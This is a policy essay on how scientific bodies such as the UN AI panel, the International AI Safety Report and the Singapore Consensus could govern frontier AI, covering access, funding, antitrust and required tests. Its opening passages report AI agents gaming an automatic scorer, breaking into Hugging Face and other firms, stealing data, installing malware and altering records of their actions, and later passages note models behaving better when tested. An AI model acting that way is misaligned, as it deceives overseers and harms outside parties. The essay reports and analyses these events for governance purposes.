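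The agents soon found a way to produce correct answers without solving the problems as intended, but an automatic scorer might still reject those answers. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. They also altered records of their actions. No person directed the individual steps, and OpenAI did not notice the break-in for a week.

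The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had no investigators of its own. Its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on disclosures by the two companies, METR's investigation and wider research. But OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led to the attack began in May. OpenAI's own account also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. So the panel could not establish for itself how much those instructions had contributed to the attack.

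### The September brief and its critics

The brief came out on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's admission, as world leaders gathered in New York. The members defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio lists three conditions that could lead to it: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. He says all three have now occurred together outside a laboratory.

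The panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had failed. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. People had stopped these agents, but the panel did not accept this as evidence that people could stop more capable ones. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. Instead of making recommendations, it described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, as options for governments.

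Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel blamed the wrong party. Like LeCun, they say the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. In their view, anyone who gives a system a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and leaves the rules unenforced should expect harmful shortcuts. They object to language that attributes motives to agents, and would rather hold companies liable for the damage than argue about catastrophic risk.

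They are right that governments can punish careless security without first settling a scientific dispute. But the panel did mention careless security, and it gave reasons for doubting that liability is enough: a court may struggle to establish what caused the harm or what counts as reasonable care, and the losses could exceed what one company can pay. A lawsuit also comes after the damage, so it helps little if people cannot regain control.

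Whichever side is right, the panel analysed a new kind of incident in two months, while a typical study by the US academies takes at least 18 months. To move that quickly, the panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version".

### How the climate panel involves governments

The obvious model for such a body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988. Its authors assess published research and do no new research for the panel. Governments help choose the questions and nominate authors. Experts write the chapters and send drafts for comment, first to other experts and later to governments as well. The 2021 volume on the physical science had 234 authors, who dealt with more than 78,000 comments.

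Finally, delegates from the member governments meet the authors and go through the summary for policymakers line by line. A delegation can object to any sentence, and the others must find wording that it will accept. The authors can refuse changes that contradict their chapters. A government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of activists. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, helped prepare the UN climate treaty that governments agreed on two years later.

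Line-by-line approval also lets governments remove what embarrasses them. In 2014 they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the authors kept the material in the full report. Approval does not guarantee support, either. In 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5 degrees of warming, but two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a motion to "welcome" the report at climate talks.

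The UN's AI panel works in almost the opposite way to the IPCC. Governments appointed its members but do not approve its text, and the UN says it does not review or approve the findings either. An IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, whereas the AI panel reports every year. A much slower schedule would struggle to keep up with AI. If the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, which is the slower of the two rates the panel cites, it would grow more than a thousandfold in six years.

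### Oweke on independence without rules

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke argues that such a body needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and that each can weaken the other. Governments ignore experts who seem unaware of their countries' circumstances, but scientists stop trusting experts who let governments edit what they write. Oweke, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, used to represent a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He recalls that these countries wanted governments to have some way to guide the panel, and that richer countries fiercely opposed this.

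The resolution on the AI panel was a vague compromise. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member states sets the rules for handling conflicts of interest, reviewing drafts and settling disputes. The AI panel has no plenary, so its members have to create these rules themselves while writing a report every year. They meet mostly online, and few of them know UN procedure. On the day they were appointed, Britain urged them to agree on their working methods and publish them. Tucker and colleagues could not find an explanation in the July report of how the panel decides what to include when members disagree.

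Nearly every government wanted the panel to be independent of large technology companies. Yet Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at such companies in the United States, and notes that some of these firms face accusations of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. The United Nations' *Panel Members* shows who they are:

- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya.
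- Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind.
- Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta.
- Silvio Savarese is chief scientist of Salesforce, a business software company.

The panel's four industry scientists are too few to outvote its other 36 members, and a panel on frontier AI without any would know less about its subject. The larger worry is that the other members may defer to them on technical questions that only insiders can answer. By including them, the panel also accepted some conflicts of interest, yet it gained no member from OpenAI or Anthropic.

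The panel's funding raises a similar problem. Its donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from technology. Tucker and colleagues found no donation amounts or conditions in the July report, and no declarations of members' interests. The UN requires members to disclose their interests, but the European Medicines Agency also lets anyone search its experts' declarations. In September, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (2026) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties do not prove that anyone influenced the findings, and the brief on Hugging Face was unflattering to OpenAI. But the panel could have avoided much of the suspicion by publishing the details first.

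Oweke writes that governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, because UN agencies compete for mandates and money. But that office now coordinates it, with staff from two other agencies.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and Bengio chairs it. The first full edition, in January 2025, had 96 contributors, and the second, in February 2026, had more than 100. About 30 governments, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser. The advisers comment on drafts, but the writers decide what the report includes.

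The International AI Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI: its capabilities, its risks, and how well known safeguards work. This narrower scope allows it to go into more technical detail than the UN panel. It added two short updates in the autumn of 2025 because a yearly report could not keep up with the field. Like the UN panel, it makes no policy recommendations, and Bommasani classes it as evidence synthesis rather than consensus formation.

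No government has to respond to the International AI Safety Report. When leaders met in Paris in February 2025, days after the first edition appeared, their joint statement imposed no new duties on developers, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. The United States reportedly did not back the report's second edition either. According to dig.watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*, one speaker at a discussion of that edition wanted someone to define "step one… step two… and by whom".

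The report has also had some indirect influence. It popularised the phrase "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting until it may be too late, and the UN panel built its own report around the same idea. Bengio, who chaired the report, also chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Some of the same ideas therefore entered a legal text, though the report's influence is hard to separate from his.

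### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government has twice invited AI scientists to agree on what safety researchers should study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the results of the second meeting, held in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Others came from government safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea, but the list of contributors includes no US government agency.

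The contributors sorted research problems into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and helping society withstand failures. They added the last area in 2026 because misuse and accidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Their priorities include tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to keep people from removing safeguards from open-weight models.

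The contributors describe the document as a scientific consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document". They say they hope it will inform funding, and it may influence which projects get money, much as an academy's research agenda does. No major funder appears to have made it a condition of a grant. Agreement was also easier because the document deals with research priorities. A Chinese company and an American one can both want better safety tests without giving anything up, but they would have to give something up to accept a limit on what they may train.

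Andrew Yao and other prominent Chinese scientists sat on the steering committee with Bengio, Stuart Russell and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This is the best evidence that AI scientists can meet across the political divide. But Bengio also leads the other two bodies, and Mindermann was scientific lead of the 2025 Safety Report, so the three bodies' conclusions are not three independent opinions when they agree.

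### Scoring the panels

The table rates each body on the four conditions that helped biology's academy set norms, and includes the academy and the climate panel for comparison. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Body | Credibility | Legitimacy | Access | Adoption channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Academy of Sciences, 1974–76 | High | High among biologists, disputed by local residents | High: biologists did the experiments | Strong: NIH grants |
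| Climate panel (IPCC) | High | High: governments approve the summaries | High: most of the data is public | Moderate: treaty negotiations |
| UN panel on AI | Moderate: strong members, unpublished interests | High in most countries, low in the United States | Low: companies decide what to disclose | Weak: a yearly discussion |
| *International AI Safety Report* | High | Moderate: governments nominate advisers | Low: mostly published research | Weak: officials may use it or not |
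| Singapore Consensus | Moderate: developers' staff helped write it | Moderate: wide membership, one host government | Moderate: some contributors build the models | Weak: hopes of influencing funders |

The three AI bodies do reasonably well on credibility and legitimacy, which suggests that AI's leading scientists can be brought together. Access is a more serious weakness. The Singapore meeting had the best access because people who build frontier models attended, but they contributed as individuals and presumably could not share their employers' secrets. Climate scientists seldom face this problem because they can measure things like sea temperature without the cooperation of oil companies.

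All three have weak means of getting their findings adopted. The UN panel's findings go to the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and has no power to regulate. Its discussions feed into a summary by the co-chairs, according to a United Nations transcript. In February the United States called the Dialogue an overreach too. The panel's next annual report is due in time for the Dialogue's second session in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

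### Why an assessment is not a norm

Even with better access and a stronger channel, the UN panel would still not be a body like Berg's committee, because its job is to assess facts, such as how often AI models deceive the people testing them, and not to write norms for what people should do. To write a norm, scientists have to choose which work it covers and who must comply. They also have to judge how much risk is worth taking, which evidence alone cannot settle.

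The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), probably the most respected assessment body in the world, has assessed research on cooling the planet by putting reflective particles high in the atmosphere, but it does not decide who may test the idea. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned a balloon flight in Sweden to try out equipment for such a test. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected, and the project's own advisory committee recommended waiting. The IPCC had no part in that decision, and the flight never took place.

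A norm does not have to wait for a full assessment either. The Berg letter addressed a danger that had not been demonstrated, in a couple of pages, and any biologist who read it knew which experiments to put off. The UN panel's July report cites more than 380 sources, but an engineer at OpenAI could read all of it without learning whether to change anything at work.

The two jobs also call for different ways of handling dissent. Ressa said that the most contested findings required the most evidence and negotiation, and that everything in the report had met that standard. This is a sensible way to write a statement of facts that governments in Washington and Beijing can both use, but a poor way to restrict research, because a few determined opponents could hold up any rule. At Asilomar, by contrast, a majority could overrule Lederberg and Watson.

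Bengio's argument for keeping the jobs apart deserves some weight. If the panel told companies what to do, governments that disliked the advice would have a reason to attack the evidence as well. The US academies' troubles over climate suggest that he is right to worry, although they drew attacks partly for work that only described evidence. But his argument assumes that someone else will tell companies what to do, and the governments in the Global Dialogue cannot replace scientists who know which experiments are dangerous.

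A companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus comes closest to setting norms of anything the three bodies have produced. It lists ten principles for managing AI agents. Under "least privilege", for example, an agent should have only the permissions its task requires, and under "interruptibility" people should be able to stop it. An inspector could check whether an AI company follows rules like these, much as a university committee checked containment in a biology laboratory. The contributors, who included a researcher from OpenAI, concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers needed stronger incentives to use them.

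## What could build scientific authority over AI

No AI company has to adopt the Singapore principles for AI agents, and no inspector has a right to enter a company to check whether it follows them. Lawyers, executives and researchers have suggested many remedies, but most would provide only one of the four conditions that biology's academy met in 1975. A scientific body with real influence over AI would therefore probably need several of these remedies at once.

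### A right to examine frontier models

Outside scientists now get internal access to AI companies by invitation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes an October arrangement in which Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace but kept the power to require some redactions.

*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) explains why invitations are not enough. After OpenAI admitted in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found three earlier break-ins by its models at other firms. The models were able to do this because a contractor had mistakenly given a test system internet access. They took data in one break-in and installed malicious software in another. Nobody detected the break-ins at the time, and the public learned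 of them only because Anthropic chose to disclose them.

Leicht, in *send them in*, wants the government to keep a few people from an outside organisation permanently in each company, with access to internal messages and logs and the ability to question executives. The most dangerous decisions, such as how to set up a training run, may come long before there is a product to test. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), includes a similar proposal for embedded evaluators among its five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, audits, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace.

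Companies object that every additional person with access could leak or sell their secrets. One answer is to match the level of access to what is being tested. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, distinguish black-box access, in which an auditor uses a model as a customer would, from white-box access, which can extend to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. They report a proposal that private auditors handle routine black-box tests, while public auditors with security clearances examine critical risks. That would reduce leaks, but it would also let governments decide which scientists get access.

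European law already gives researchers a comparable right to social media data. Under the Digital Services Act, they can apply to a national regulator for data held by a very large platform. The platform may object that the request would expose trade secrets, but the regulator decides. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the platform X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The right doesn't cover AI developers' internal records, but it shows that a legislature can let a regulator, rather than the company, decide who gets access.

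A more modest right would protect scientists who test released models. A company can close the account of a researcher who tries to make its model misbehave. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to punish researchers who do this in good faith. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, has held a workshop with a session on laws to protect evaluators. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes its approach as "trust but verify", but verification is hard if researchers can lose access to a model because of what they find.

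### Public compute

Scientists also need their own computers. In January 2023 a US government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource to give university researchers computing power and data. The National Science Foundation began a pilot a year later, with contributions from companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. California's 2025 law on frontier AI created a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

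A public computing cluster could help researchers work out whether safety tests measure anything. They can study this on open-weight models if they have enough compute to repeat one another's experiments. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. Public compute would help train experts who do not work for a developer, although the pilot is not fully independent either, because it relies on donated computing power. A cluster would not give researchers access to unreleased models, and no likely public budget would let universities train models as large as the companies' best.

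### Independent money and rules on interests

Anthropic's independence rules for its evaluators are sensible, but the company picks the evaluators and applies the rules itself. Besides METR, it has chosen SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also sells its clients services built on Claude, so a stricter judge of independence might have rejected it.

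Charities are an alternative source of money, but much philanthropic spending on AI safety comes from technology fortunes, including that of Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Government money also carries risks, as the US academies have found.

A better precedent may be the Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution. Since 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry have each paid about half of its core budget, and neither side controls its findings. In the 1990s a Harvard study linked fine particles in the air to early death. Industry groups wanted the raw data, which the Harvard team had promised participants it would keep confidential. At Harvard's request, the institute chose outside scientists to reanalyse the data. In 2000 they largely confirmed the original findings, and the participants' records stayed private.

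AI companies and a government could fund an institute in the same way, with the companies paying a compulsory levy instead of donating, so that none could stop paying after a bad review. The institute would still depend on the companies to some extent. US drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992, and critics have complained ever since that the agency treats the companies as clients. Strict rules on shareholdings would exclude many of the people who know frontier models best, though the institute could still hear them as witnesses.

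### Open membership, public hearings and recorded dissent

Anyone could apply to join the UN panel on AI, but the UN did not explain how it chose among qualified applicants. A new body could easily publish its shortlist and the reasons for its choices.

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a way for scientists to settle disputes in public, which others later called a science court. Advocates on each side of a technical question would present evidence and cross-examine one another before scientists from neighbouring fields, who would rule on the facts and leave policy to elected officials. A presidential advisory group recommended an experiment in 1976, but the idea was never fully tested. Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so neatly, and they feared that the public would take a provisional ruling for a final one. Bommasani's proposal for debates at NeurIPS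 avoids part of this problem because nobody would issue a verdict.

A committee can also reach a verdict and still show who disagreed. The scientists who advise the FDA on new drugs have long voted in public and explained their votes. The National Academies allow written dissents, though members rarely write them. In the academies' 2002 report on fuel economy rules, most of the committee estimated that making cars lighter and smaller had probably caused 1,300 to 2,600 extra deaths on US roads in 1993. Two members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, explained in an appendix why they disagreed. Officials could read both arguments and see how many members accepted each. Companies that want delay can quote a dissent, but they can usually find a dissenting scientist anyway.

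Public participation in AI has been tried on a small scale. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. The participants could not require the company to use those principles in its products. The citizens' review board in Cambridge in 1977, by contrast, advised a council that could close a laboratory.

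### Ways to make a scientific standard binding

Licensing would be the most direct way to get the tests that scientists recommend adopted. Nobody could train or release a model above some threshold without a licence, which would require those tests. David Sacks, an investor and former adviser to President Trump, has mocked the ideas of Anthropic's Dario Amodei as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

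The US government already holds back AI models without a scientific standard for doing so. ARI, an advocacy group, wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". In 1975 biologists had specific recommendations and needed an agency to adopt them, whereas AI officials have begun to use their power before scientists have agreed on what officials should require.

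The details of a law can make a requirement to evaluate AI models nearly worthless. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without an evaluation. Developers would therefore benefit whenever CAISI was short of staff.

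Freedman and Hadfield prefer independent verification. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, and Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University. They support the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would license private organisations to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. They expect a market for verifiers to draw expertise out of the AI companies over time.

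Supporters of private verification for AI point out that Boeing does not decide alone whether a plane is ready to fly. Boeing is an awkward example, because the US aviation regulator had delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing employees before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Private verifiers could have a similar weakness. If an AI company chooses and pays its verifier, the verifier has a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies were with mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A regulator could remove most of that incentive by assigning verifiers to companies and paying them from a levy.

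Using government purchasing would require less new law. US agencies can generally buy only cloud computing services that meet federal security standards, so companies that want the contracts follow them. An agency could likewise refuse to buy AI from developers that skip certain tests. But the government can also use its purchasing to impose political preferences. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and his officials decided what that meant.

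Insurers could also demand tests. In 1894 fire insurers began to fund the electrical testing that became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark still appears on American appliances. Freedman and Hadfield argue that AI has been difficult to insure because insurers lack a trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risk. One start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, already combines a standard, audits and insurance for businesses that use AI agents. This approach could work for ordinary losses such as leaked data, but it would do little about a catastrophe that no insurer could pay for. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and there have been none on that scale.

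So far the companies have accepted only voluntary commitments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, agreeing to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. If it does, the outside auditors will need a standard to audit against, which a scientific body could write.

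### The antitrust obstacle

Companies could agree on limits among themselves without waiting for legislation, but US antitrust law may forbid that. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly looks much like one to give customers less for their money. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

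Good motives may not protect an agreement among competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics forbade members to compete on price for a contract. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court answered that competitors cannot defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. Paul Berg's group did not face this problem in 1974 because university biologists were not selling rival products.

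On 12 September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to slow down. He asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded favourably the same day. Altman added that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption.

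Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of all such subscribers. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI progress, which would make subscriptions less valuable. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs trace the agreement to the July letter from AI company employees. They object to "collective restraint", but accept that any company may slow down on its own and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption.

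Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and the plaintiffs may well lose. The suit can still deter companies from useful cooperation, because a company that loses an antitrust case normally pays three times the plaintiffs' losses.

Few people in government support the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt in the Senate to pass one. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration thinks the companies want protection from competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern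 the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Part of the problem is that people mean different things by the request. Amodei, in his essay, asked for permission to hold certain conversations, whereas Law360 describes companies seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

Most antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. In the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), several recommend business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. One warns of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another notes that agencies can withdraw outdated guidance more easily than Congress can amend a law.

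The timing is good because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are rewriting their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) has asked them to include safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. An article in Lawfare suggests copying the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Such an exemption would cover warnings about a dangerous model more easily than an agreement to postpone its release. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law already leaves companies more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver implies.

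The experts' answers do not mention that guidance leaves companies open to private lawsuits. A business review letter states what the Justice Department plans to do, but a subscriber can still sue. A public requirement would be safer for the companies. If a government orders all developers to pass certain tests, each can obey the law without making a deal with a rival. Scientists could write those tests without asking competitors to agree on anything.

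### An academy decides which tests come before internal use

Congress could ask the National Academies which tests a model must pass before its developer uses it internally. Most proposed rules apply only once a company releases a model. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a model may help build its successor long before any customer sees the model.

Congress could commission a study by writing the question into law, paying for the work in advance and naming CAISI as the agency that will receive the answer. It would also state how much risk it will tolerate, since that is a judgment for elected officials. The committee would only have to work out which tests would show that a model stays within that limit. Today this would fail at once because Congress has made no such request. The academies also avoid subjects with thin evidence, and President Trump has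 told officials to consider cutting off their federal funding.

Anyone may nominate candidates for the committee's 15 seats. The committee needs specialists in AI testing, computer security, statistics and biology; engineers who have certified aircraft or nuclear plants; and two or three members with no technical background. No member may own shares in an AI developer or have worked for one in the past two years. Company scientists testify and answer questions but do not vote. The academies could organise this now, but they would struggle to find enough independent people who have worked with unreleased models.

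Members may see whatever a company's own safety staff see, including test results for unreleased models, training records and incident reports. They read the most sensitive material on the company's premises. If the company wants a passage removed from the published report, CAISI decides whether to remove it, and the report states what kind of evidence is missing. At present, the company makes that decision. METR, for example, could share its main conclusions about Anthropic but not most of the evidence behind them.

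The committee's tests could miss rare dangerous behaviour, a scientific problem that no law can remove. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in a fraction p of its runs. The chance of seeing no dangerous behaviour in n independent test runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, so even 3,000 faultless runs leave open a failure rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, a company that starts a million agent runs a day could have 1,000 failures daily. Some models can also detect tests and may behave better during them, which makes faultless runs even weaker evidence of safety.

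This is one reason why, as Scholefield and colleagues report, the UK's AI Security Institute says that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. The committee could respond as the biologists did at Asilomar, where they matched precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Its first list might look like this:

| Internal use | What the developer must show first |
|---|---|
| Staff ask questions and check every answer | Results of standard tests for dangerous abilities |
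| Agents work in a sealed environment | Outside specialists have tried to break out of it for a fixed period and failed |
| Agents can change company software or use the internet | Monitors catch a set share of deliberately planted attempts at sabotage |
| Agents help to train the next model | Embedded evaluators have examined the training records and all earlier incidents |

Most of these requirements test the precautions around the model, so they would be useful even if the model hid its intentions. A developer could combine the results in a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below the legal limit.

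Members of a scientific body for AI would vote by name on each line, and two-thirds would have to approve it. NIH's advisory committee also voted item by item in December 1975. Members who voted against a line would explain why and say what evidence would change their minds. Today the academies' committees normally argue in private.

The committee publishes a first list after six months and revises it every three months. At the rates of progress the UN panel cited, the complexity of tasks AI can do would grow about 1.8-fold to 2.8-fold in those first six months, and at least 6-fold during a typical academy study. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues more generally for ongoing evaluation in place of occasional tests. The academies do not revise published studies, so they would need a standing committee with authority to amend its own report.

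CAISI would turn the list into a rule for every developer in the United States above a size that Congress sets. A developer could not move a model to a riskier use until CAISI, or a verifier it assigns, confirmed the evidence. A missed deadline would not count as approval. No such law exists today. Enforcement would be harder than it was for gene splicing, because biologists had to describe their work to get a grant, while a company can start using a model internally without telling anyone. CAISI would have to rely on embedded evaluators and on employees willing to report a breach, and it would have no authority over developers abroad.

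Even without the last step, the list could be useful. The companies that signed the White House accord could ask their auditors to apply it, and a company that refused would have to explain why its own tests were better.

### The case against a single authority

A respected body can be wrong, and its reputation makes the error harder to correct. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. That July, 239 scientists backed an appeal for health authorities to recognise airborne transmission, but the organisation did not plainly call the virus airborne until late 2021. An AI academy that approved a bad test could mislead every developer at once.

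In 2007, the philosopher Kevin Zollman gave a mathematical reason for concern. He simulated scientists choosing between two methods, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist tried the method that seemed best and shared the results with some or all of the others. When everyone shared everything, a run of bad luck with the better method could lead the whole group to abandon it, and then nobody collected the data that would have corrected the mistake. Groups whose members shared results with fewer colleagues learned more slowly but settled on the better method more often, because somebody usually kept trying it. Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues later found that the effect appears mainly when the problem is hard and the scientists are few, which is largely true of research on controlling advanced AI.

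Capture by industry is a more familiar danger. Large companies can afford tests that would ruin a small competitor, so they may welcome a demanding standard if they help write it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. A committee of academics might own fewer shares in AI companies but still depend on them for data, consulting work and jobs for their students.

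In 1976, citizens of Cambridge objected that expertise gives nobody a right to choose other people's risks. The same objection applies here, and an official may find it convenient to hide a political choice behind a committee. The committee in the example would avoid these problems only if Congress actually set the tolerable risk. A vague instruction to keep models "safe" would leave the scientists to decide how much risk is tolerable.

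Several bodies might do better than one. Scholefield and colleagues report that Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis recommend multiple, complementary scientific reports with different contributors, because countries have different priorities and expertise. Scholefield and colleagues also discuss a "regulatory market", an idea Gillian Hadfield developed with Jack Clark of Anthropic. Accredited private auditors would compete in this market, which would give them a reason to invent better tests.

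Competition helps produce evidence, because when two institutes examine the same model and disagree, outsiders learn that the question is open. It is much less suited to binding rules, because a developer that can choose among standards will be tempted to choose the easiest. Cambridge reached a reasonable compromise by accepting NIH's guidelines as a minimum and adding stricter conditions. Governments could do the same with AI by adopting one public list of required tests, which states could add to and rival scientists could criticize. If each test had an expiry date, the committee responsible for the list would have to answer those criticisms before renewing it.
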